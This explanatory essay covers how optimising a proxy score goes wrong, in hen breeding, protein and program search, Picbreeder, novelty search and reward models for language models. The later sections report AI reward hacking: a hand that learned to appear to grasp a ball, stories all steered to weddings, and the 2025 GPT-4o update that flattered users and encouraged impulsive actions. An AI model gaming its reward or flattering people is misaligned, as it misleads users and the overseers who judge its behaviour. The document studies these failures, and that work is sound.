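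### Why the cage worked better than a penalty

Breeders could instead have kept scoring individual hens and subtracted points for aggression. Ellen and colleagues describe a similar programme that counted how often each hen pecked others' feathers. Feather pecking fell significantly within three generations. But watching hens takes too long for commercial use, and a count of attacks misses inherited differences in how likely a hen is to become a victim. The cage's record reflects both the tendency to attack and the tendency to be attacked, and nobody has to watch the hens to obtain it.

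Muir, Bijma and Schinckel's quail experiment isolates the effect of how birds are grouped. They bred two lines for weight at 43 days, keeping the birds in cages of 16 and ranking them with the same statistical method. Half-siblings shared a cage in the first line, while no two birds in a cage had the same father in the second. Weight rose by 1.30 g per hatch in the first line and 0.13 g in the second, and mortality was 6.6% and 8.5%, respectively.

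Scoring in both lines already penalized deaths, because a bird that died before weighing counted as 0 g. In the mixed cages, that zero lowered the ranking of the victim's family but not the attacker's. In the family cages, victim and attacker were relatives, so the zero also counted against the attacker's genes, which made the penalty useful.

The estimates from this experiment also explain why ordinary selection achieved so little. The variance of direct effects was 24.6 and the covariance was −1.2, so the expression for unrelated groups gives 24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6. That leaves about a quarter of the response direct effects alone would produce.

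In another quail line, the researchers estimated each bird's direct and social effects separately and gave the social effect a weight of n − 1 in the formula, as the model recommends. Muir and colleagues report that this worked much better than ordinary selection, but not as well as theory predicted. They blame errors in the estimated variances, and add that selection itself changes the variances. Scoring a whole cage doesn't require estimating them.

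This works well only if relatives share the cage. If all 12 hens have the harmful genes from the earlier example, the cage average falls by 12 eggs, but if only one hen has them, it falls by 1, which is hard to detect among other differences between cages. Selecting whole families also leads to inbreeding. Muir and colleagues calculate that giving the group's record a weight of only 20% would work nearly as well in quail and would draw parents from more families.

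### Harm that stays inside the animal

Scoring the whole cage corrects for harm that reduces another hen's laying or survival. It does little about harm that affects neither, such as a painful injury to a hen that keeps laying.

*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed problems of this wider kind. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield*, a paper on dairy cows, quotes its conclusion that animals bred for high production have fewer resources left for other demands, such as coping with stress. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which the proxy can eventually rise only by taking resources from the features it omits. The dairy paper notes that extra feed can help until resources become limited again.

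Selecting for productivity can improve or worsen behaviour as a side effect, and the direction is hard to predict without measuring it. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites one study in which selecting poultry for weight when young made the birds less aggressive, and evidence that selecting for egg production made hens more aggressive.

### Proteins and the assay

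Directed evolution applies the breeder's method to molecules. A laboratory makes many mutated copies of a gene and puts them into cells, which build the corresponding proteins. The laboratory measures the proteins with an assay, or laboratory test, and mutates the genes for the best proteins again. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using this method to evolve enzymes.

A rule of thumb in the field is that you get what you screen for. Suppose a laboratory wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water, but its assay uses warm water because the reaction is faster and easier to see. The search will favour enzymes that work well in warm water. Some of them may also work in cold water, but the assay does not select for that.

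Even with a good assay, there are far too many candidates to test. Green fluorescent protein (GFP), which makes certain jellyfish glow, is a chain of 238 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds. There are 4,522 ways to change one position, about 10 million ways to change two and about 15 billion ways to change three. Laboratories therefore measure a sample of variants and train a model to predict the assay result for the others. This model, called a surrogate evaluator, can score a new sequence without anyone making the protein.

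The surrogate is most reliable for sequences similar to those in its training data, but a search for higher scores soon moves away from those sequences. Suppose the training data contain ten mutations that each make the protein slightly brighter on their own. A model that has learned to add up their effects will give its highest score to the variant with all ten. But ten changes at once may stop the protein from folding, in which case it won't glow at all, and the model had no examples of this to learn from.

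Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, demonstrated the problem on GFP. They trained a predictor on sequences close to the natural one, then used it without updating it to guide a search over a wider range. As the selected sequences moved away from the training data, their predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. This brief illustration used only one predictor, so it doesn't show how often such searches fail or how large the errors usually are.

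### Revising the evaluator during the search

Liu and colleagues' remedy, a system also called Janus, keeps changing the predictor as the search moves. They tested it on five engineering tasks, not on GFP. The candidates were programs, such as one that plans how to charge a battery quickly without wearing it out. Simulations replaced the laboratory measurement, and they call each simulation a real evaluation.

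Janus runs two searches side by side. A language model writes candidate programs in one and evaluators in the other. Evaluators are small programs that predict a candidate's real score. An evaluator for battery charging might combine peak temperature with signs of chemical wear, and Janus sets the weights by fitting them to the real evaluations so far. The form of the equation comes from the model's knowledge of engineering, so Janus can work with few measurements.

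New candidates receive predicted scores and wait in a pool. At intervals, Janus sends one for a real evaluation, favouring those with high predicted scores, those that are unfamiliar, and those for which the evaluators' predictions differ. Only candidates that pass a real evaluation can become parents or count as the best so far, so a wrong prediction can waste a measurement but can't put a bad candidate into the breeding population. Janus also sends some candidates for real evaluation without ranking them, in case every evaluator has scored a good one too low.

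Janus selects evaluators mainly by whether their top choices include the best measured candidates, since an error about a mediocre candidate matters little. Each evaluator also has a credit for each region of the search, meaning a group of similar programs:

credit = (1 − α) × F + α × g, where α = m / (m + κ)

F is the evaluator's general score on past measurements, and g reflects how often and how much the candidates it recommended in that region improved on the best so far. m is the number of those candidates with a real evaluation, and κ controls how quickly g outweighs F as m grows. If F is 0.8 and κ is 5, an evaluator whose first five recommendations in a region all fail to improve on the best so far has an α of 0.5 and a g of 0, so its credit there falls to 0.4. It can still keep its influence in other regions.

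The baseline search evolved candidate programs but not evaluators. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement, and how many thousand language-model tokens it used per real evaluation.

| Task | Evaluations: Janus | Evaluations: baseline | Saving | Tokens: Janus | Tokens: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery | 32 | 82 | 61% | 20.1 | 7.3 |
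| Managing network queues | 100 | 222 | 55% | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 40 | 48 | 17% | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 3 | 15 | 80% | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 5 | 29 | 83% | 7.9 | 2.7 |

The average saving was 59.1%, and Janus also finished with a better result on all five tasks. It used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per real evaluation as the baseline. On the wavelength task, multiplying the two columns gives roughly 1 million tokens for Janus and 270,000 for the baseline, and the extra tokens saved eight evaluations. That is worthwhile if an evaluation takes ten hours, but not if it takes a few seconds.

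The evolved evaluators were also better at ranking new candidates. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues fitted the original evaluator and an evolved one to the same data, then tested both on 40 candidates from later in the search, where a fixed predictor is most likely to go wrong. A score of 1 means an evaluator ranks the top three correctly. The score rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for batteries, from 0 to 0.69 for network queues and from 0.61 to 0.92 for light.

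Other results suggest that fresh measurements alone are not enough. A standard statistical surrogate, trained on real evaluations of earlier programs, did worse than the baseline on four of the five tasks. A poor predictor can be worse than none, because it uses up measurements on the wrong candidates. The quality of the language model also mattered. With a weaker model on the battery task, Janus trailed the baseline on average during the search, although it finished ahead.

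Each method ran only three times per task, and some results varied widely between runs. The direction is consistent across the five tasks, but the exact savings could easily change with more runs.

### A measurement to return to

Fresh measurements show when a high prediction is wrong and provide data for a better one. Without them, Janus could not tell a good new evaluator from a bad one. It could check only how well the evaluators fit old data or agree with one another, and evaluators trained on the same old examples can agree about an unfamiliar candidate and all be wrong.

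The remedy also depends on how accurate the measurement is. In the battery task, the real evaluation simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, and a formula then estimates the battery's lifetime from its early loss of capacity. Janus kept its evaluators consistent with that estimate, but if the simulation omits a way in which real batteries fail, Janus cannot detect the omission. A laboratory could check by charging a physical cell 100 times, which takes about four days and gives an early sign of its lifetime, or by running it until it fails.

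Researchers can revise predictors of human preference in a similar way, as long as people are willing to judge new answers. They can't do this for predictors of a research idea's long-run importance, because nobody can yet judge that importance reliably.

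## Picbreeder and novelty search: a person as the judge, or no target at all

No instrument measures how attractive a picture is, but people can compare pictures, and interactive evolution uses their choices instead of a formula for beauty. The program shows several variants, a person picks the ones they like, and the program breeds the next generation from them.

The idea of using a person as the judge goes back to Biomorphs, a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It drew small branching figures from a short list of numbers, showed the user several mutants of the current figure, and bred from whichever one the user chose. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) lists later uses of the method, including sketching faces for the police, correcting distorted speech and generating jazz melodies.

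### How Picbreeder works

In 2007, a group at the University of Central Florida opened Picbreeder, a website where visitors could breed pictures. There are about 10^1,444,944 possible colour pictures of 500 × 400 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. Picbreeder therefore evolved small networks that draw pictures, called compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), instead of evolving the pixels directly.

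A CPPN takes a pixel's coordinates x and y and its distance d from the centre, and returns the pixel's brightness and colour. The program repeats this for every pixel. Each node in the network applies a simple function, such as a sine or a bell curve. For example, suppose the brightness is e^(−x²), where x is 0 down the middle of the picture. Points at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 both get a brightness of 0.78, so the picture is a bright band that fades equally on both sides. A sine of y would instead give horizontal stripes. If a mutation adds a node that takes its input only from the bell curve, the new pattern will be symmetrical too, so a single mutation can change both eyes of a face.

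The NEAT algorithm (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) mutates the networks. It starts with very small ones, changes the strengths of their connections, and occasionally adds a node or a connection, so the pictures can become more detailed over the generations. The user sees 15 pictures at a time, selects one or more as parents, and gets 15 new ones. A user who likes a result can publish it, and anyone else can "branch" it, or continue evolving it from there.

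### How far a person's patience goes

Secretan and colleagues cite an estimate that one person usually judges 10 to 20 generations before stopping. At 15 pictures per generation, that is 150 to 300 candidates, far fewer than AlphaEvolve or FunSearch uses.

Pooling votes is a poor way around this limit. The Living Image Project, an earlier website, waited for 300 votes before producing each new generation and completed 25 generations in 14 months. Voters who wanted different things could also cancel one another out. Branching lets each person follow their own taste and still build on other people's work. The average published image on Picbreeder had gone through about 20 generations in its final session but 151 in total, over a chain of about ten earlier sessions.

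By August 2010, Picbreeder users had published more than 7,500 images, many of them recognisable as faces, animals or landscapes. The site had received over 85,000 visits, but only about 500 users had registered, and one of them had published over 2,500 images. The ten most productive users made more than half of the top-rated images, so the collection mostly reflects the taste of a small group.

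An image's total number of generations barely correlated with its average rating (0.088). Picbreeder kept producing pictures that people liked, but the later ones were not better by any common standard. Secretan and colleagues also found that most top-rated images did not descend directly from other top-rated images. Their averages imply that only about 37% did, so breeding only from top-rated images would have excluded the parents of the rest.

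### Turning discoveries into goals

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again, setting each one as the goal. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and kind of network as Picbreeder, but a score for similarity to the goal replaced the person as judge.

The score compared the brightness of each pixel, and the difference between neighbouring pixels, in the candidate and the target. If c is one of these values in the candidate and t is the same value in the target, then

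difference = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

fitness = 1 − (average difference)²

A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted any score above 0.75 as a success. They say this threshold allows an average error of 5.75%, but it allows about 14% under the formula as printed, which would make the test more lenient.

The automated search also had far more candidates. Woolley and Stanley ran it 20 times for each target, and each run used 150 images per generation for up to 30,000 generations, or up to 4.5 million images. Picbreeder's users had together gone through about 140,000 generations, or roughly 2.1 million images, by the time Secretan and colleagues described the site.

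| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original network | Connections in the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

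Even the successful runs took hundreds of times as many generations as the originals, and their networks were larger than necessary. The complexity of the target can't be the whole explanation, because no run found the Warp, even though it came from a smaller network than the Eye.

Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the images leading to a goal often don't look like the goal. The Skull's ancestors on Picbreeder looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept them because they were appealing in themselves, but a doughnut scores poorly on resemblance to a skull. Scoring by resemblance rewards small patches that match the target in one place, and each patch needs extra connections, which is why the new networks were so large.

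Researchers call a score deceptive when following it leads away from the goal. This failure differs from the exploits in evolved circuits and code. Only the Skull could have earned full marks, and no candidate exploited the scoring. But the score was a poor measure of progress towards the Skull.

### Other explanations for the failure

The algorithm and the networks had already produced these images, so the experiment's design rules out the explanation that they can't.

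Woolley and Stanley also checked whether the similarity score was to blame. They gave the search the correct network structure for the Simple target, with only five connection strengths left to find, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, in a median of 135 generations. They add that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have been worse, because it would have given the doughnut an even lower score. This is persuasive for measures of overall resemblance, but they tested only one. A score that rewarded left-right symmetry first and details later might have done better on a symmetrical target.

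Later work shows that scoring by resemblance can succeed with a different kind of search. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection at once, to train a network of fixed structure to draw the Skull. The network reproduced the image exactly. The failure in 2011 therefore came from combining this score with random mutation and growing networks, rather than from the score alone.

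The same work supports Woolley and Stanley's claim that how a result is reached affects its quality. The trained network and the Picbreeder network drew the same skull, but the trained one was disorganised inside. It split single ideas into disconnected pieces and mixed up features that should have been separate. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual connections, the Picbreeder network was much better at producing meaningful variations of the picture. That would make it a better starting point for further evolution, even though both networks would get the same score if judged on the picture alone.

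Keeping more variety also helps. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret in which quality-diversity search, the family that includes MAP-Elites, improved the re-evolution of Picbreeder images. Such a search can keep a doughnut because it is the best image of its kind.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the targets were chosen after people had found them. A Picbreeder user could succeed by finding any picture worth publishing, whereas the program had to find one particular picture. If 10,000 pictures would have been worth publishing, and each was as hard to reach as the Skull, the user's task was about 10,000 times easier. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm found the Skull only once, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve it again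 from scratch. They reply that the proper measure of success is a steady supply of interesting images, not the ability to repeat one. That measure suits someone who wants any attractive picture, but not someone who needs a specific one.

### Novelty search

If nobody can tell in advance which intermediate results will be useful, a search could keep anything that is new. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this novelty search. It changes only the scoring step of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. The user chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot stops. The program runs each candidate, records its behaviour, and compares it with the rest of the population and with an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The novelty of candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

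ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours found so far. Candidates with the highest ρ become parents, and any candidate above a set threshold also enters the archive.

In Lehman and Stanley's main experiment, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze, and dist was the squared distance between two robots' final positions. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours, scores (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 20, 22 and 25 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 503. Once several robots have stopped in that corridor, another that stops near them scores low, so the search favours robots that stop elsewhere.

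The ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the hard one a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it. A control version selected parents at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Selection by | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
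| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the hard-maze figure for closeness as 4 instead of 3. With either figure, scoring by closeness did no better than chance on that maze. On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of about 18,000 robots to find a solution, while the search that scored closeness needed about 56,000.

Novelty search still used the target to decide when to stop, so the program checked whether each robot had reached the goal. That check is exact and takes almost no computing in a maze, but in a search for a beautiful picture, someone would have to look through everything the search produced. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes one way to combine novelty search with a person's guidance.

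### Does the behaviour description bring a proxy back?

Novelty search requires the user to define what counts as "different". Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, and say that the choice of behaviour description biases the search and requires care. For a robot that has to reach a certain place, recording where it stops is a well-informed choice, and probably much more useful than recording how often it turned left.

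Lehman and Stanley tested how much the description of a robot's behavior matters on the hard maze. When they recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of only at the end, novelty search worked about as well as before. They also tried much less detail, dividing the maze into a grid and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only the two coarsest grids made much difference, and even with the worse of them, which had 16 squares, the search found a solution after testing an average of about 117,000 robots.

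Novelty search did badly when it compared robots only by their distance from the goal, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far away, so the search can discard a useful position because it has already found a useless one at the same distance.

So the user doesn't have to choose the level of detail very precisely. But the descriptions that worked all recorded the robot's position, and the goal was also a position, so these tests don't show that novelty search works with a description that leaves out information relevant to the goal.

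Novelty search also depends on limits to possible behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could score as novel by heading in new directions across the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the ordinary search in 2.

Pictures have even fewer limits than an open maze. If difference is measured as the share of pixels that differ, each new black-and-white image of random static differs from every earlier one in about half its pixels, so a search that can draw static could produce it forever and keep scoring well. To reward differences that people would notice, the program needs some model of what people see.

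### A network in place of the person

A neural network can score millions of images, far more than a person could. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images and scored them with an image classifier, a network trained to name the object in a photograph. An image scored well if the classifier gave high confidence to a particular object. The search produced images that people could not recognise as anything but the classifier labelled with near certainty.

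The way a classifier calculates confidence helps to explain this. It gives each label a raw score s, then divides e^s by the sum of e^s over all labels to get probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and a pattern of stripes gets a raw score of 15 for "starfish" and 2 for every other label. The probability of "starfish" is then e¹⁵ / (e¹⁵ + 999 × e²), or about 99.8%. Because the classifier has no label for "not a picture of anything", a high probability means only that "starfish" fits much better than the other labels.

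On ordinary photographs, this confidence can be a good proxy for what people see. But the search moved to images unlike any photograph, where confidence no longer matched what people see. A person could notice the failure by glancing at one image, but the search never included that check.

Later researchers used models trained on both images and text. The blog post *Evolution, open-endedness, and the bitter lesson* describes a weekend project that evolved three-dimensional shapes to fit a caption. The project scored each shape with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Each candidate was only 15 numbers, 12 for the shape and 3 for the viewing angle. The results look like solid objects, probably because such a limited encoding can't produce the fine patterns that fool classifiers. Whether they resemble their captions is harder to judge, because the post prints each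 caption beside its shape. A better test would be to hide the captions and ask people to match them to the shapes.

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which are language models that can also process images. They gave the models no target. In each session, a model looked at 15 images, picked parents for 20 generations, then published an image that other sessions could branch from. The researchers repeated each 2,000-session experiment six times.

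Choosing this way, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro published dozens of near-copies of the same few forms, particularly ones resembling foxes and fishbones. Its lineages also moved in smaller steps than human ones. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a model's lineage reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse and refined the same forms even more persistently.

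The researchers tried to make the models' choices more varied by adding different personality descriptions, up to 1,000 in all, to the models' instructions. They scored each collection on how well its images matched 1,824 names of everyday things, how much the images varied in appearance, and how much their captions varied in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions. Higher numbers are better in every column.

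| Who chose the images | Match to everyday things | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Without the personalities, the model's collections were hardly more varied than random ones. With them, they were slightly more varied in meaning than the human collection. But Earle and colleagues found that 10% to 20% of these images were dense, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret. Such patterns were almost absent from their other experiments. They compare them to the fooling images of 2015, and suspect that each one suits several of the artificial personalities and could receive many different captions.

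They suggest captioning the same image several times to see whether the description keeps changing. This could flag many of the patterns without human help, but would miss any image that the model gave the same wrong caption every time. They also propose bringing people back, either to judge the finished images or to use the system themselves.

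## Reward models: choosing the best of many answers by predicted preference

A language model writes far more answers during training than people can read, so developers collect a limited number of human choices between answers and train a reward model to predict the rest. These predictions then replace human judgment, as the image classifier's confidence did in the search for pictures.

### Learning a score from comparisons

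To collect the data, developers show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize a penalty of −log P for each choice, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. If the person picked A, the penalty is 0.13 and the network hardly changes, but if they picked B, the penalty is 2.13 and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

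Google's timetable regression uses the same formula, but an expert has to choose its features, such as free periods and late finishes. A reward model takes in the whole text, so nobody has to list what makes an answer good, but it is harder to find out what the score depends on. The method can work with little data. In 2019, OpenAI changed the style in which its GPT-2 model continued stories, using about 5,000 samples in which people had picked the best of four continuations.

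Developers can use the finished reward model to pick the winner in best-of-n. They can also use it for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual goal of this training as the highest possible value of

average reward − λ × KL

where KL is the distance from the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

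### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. A model that stops giving half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69.

For best-of-n, the KL follows from the ranks of the answers. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. With a single draw, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With the best of n, the density at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹). The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

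KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this formula for the KL as an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, and ties make the true value smaller. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability, the KL never exceeds 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the exact KL levels off while the formula keeps rising.

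### The 2022 experiment

Researchers had often seen too much selection on a reward model make answers worse, but measuring the effect with human judges would have been very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whose "gold" score they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and tracked the gold score as the selection became stronger.

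The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy's score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constant α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

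The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows its shape for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

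The peak is broad because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In this example, any n from 17 to 2,700 gives at least 90% of the best gain.

Going past the peak loses more of the gain in reinforcement learning than in choosing the best of n answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. By the formula, a run twice as long as the one that reaches the peak loses 39% of the peak gain, and a run 2.7 times as long loses all of it. Doubling n from 147 to 294 in the table loses less than 1%.

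Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. That test makes the curve more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards. They admit that the reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A larger language model gained less from selection, probably because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's.

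Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would keep rising if the errors were independent and normally distributed.

### What a simulated human leaves out

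The experiment measures how far a proxy's score departs from the score of another model, the gold model. If the gold model gives higher scores to confident, wordy answers, the proxy learns to do the same from the gold model's labels, and both scores can rise while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

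The gold model was also perfectly consistent, whereas people contradict themselves and one another. Gao and colleagues warn against applying the curves to more capable language models, because they considered their own too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

More recent work has the same problem with simulated judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for stories on Reddit. The proxies come from the same model family and learn from its labels. The paper's additional check uses another judge from that family instead of human readers. The paper also reports that the stories converged in style, which a judge cannot penalise if it scores each story separately.

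### Later tests of the curve

Some training methods use the comparisons to adjust the language model without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

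Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment to find how the peak gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and selected from up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 prompts. The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

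For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), while √M and M fitted much worse. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula. It also held, though with a looser fit, when noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's true preference.

Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that the gain is at most proportional to the square root of either the KL or roughly log M, whichever is smaller. They conclude that developers should let the KL grow in line with log M. Since the KL of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons would justify drawing about ten times as many answers. They did not test their law with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

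*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. A developer who sees an early decline can't be sure whether the true reward will keep falling or start to rise.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues for measuring the win rate, the share of comparisons that a method's answers win, rather than the average reward. A method whose answers are slightly better than a rival's 99 times in 100 and disastrous once has a win rate of 99%, but its average reward may be far lower than the rival's. The paper finds that best-of-n can fail even by the win rate, and proposes a variant that provably avoids this failure.

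The win rate also depends on the judge. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the best of n answers beats a single ordinary answer with probability n/(n + 1) when judged by the proxy's own score, which is 99% for n = 99. This would be true even if the proxy's scores were random. But the true reward can fall short of the best achievable by an amount that grows roughly with √n.

### The wedding parties

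Researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored positive sentiment. However a story began, the model's continuation ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually led there sensibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Only informal accounts of this case exist, and they include no measurements of when the stories began to converge.

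The reward model scored one story at a time, so it could not penalize repetition across stories. If it scored a wedding slightly higher than a birthday or a reunion, a wedding was the highest-scoring ending for every story, even after a thousand others had ended the same way. A person who read ten of the stories in a row would have noticed the repetition at once.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version because the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

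The training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the button signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. If it has only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70.

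OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. The company released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become part of the training. A model that learns to please people will do well in such a trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but training had not selected for them.

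OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

### Choosing a model by public vote

Companies also select among whole models. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the votes into a score for each model. By 2025, a high ranking on the site had become valuable publicity.

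*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. This is best-of-n with the variants as the candidates and the public as the evaluator. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

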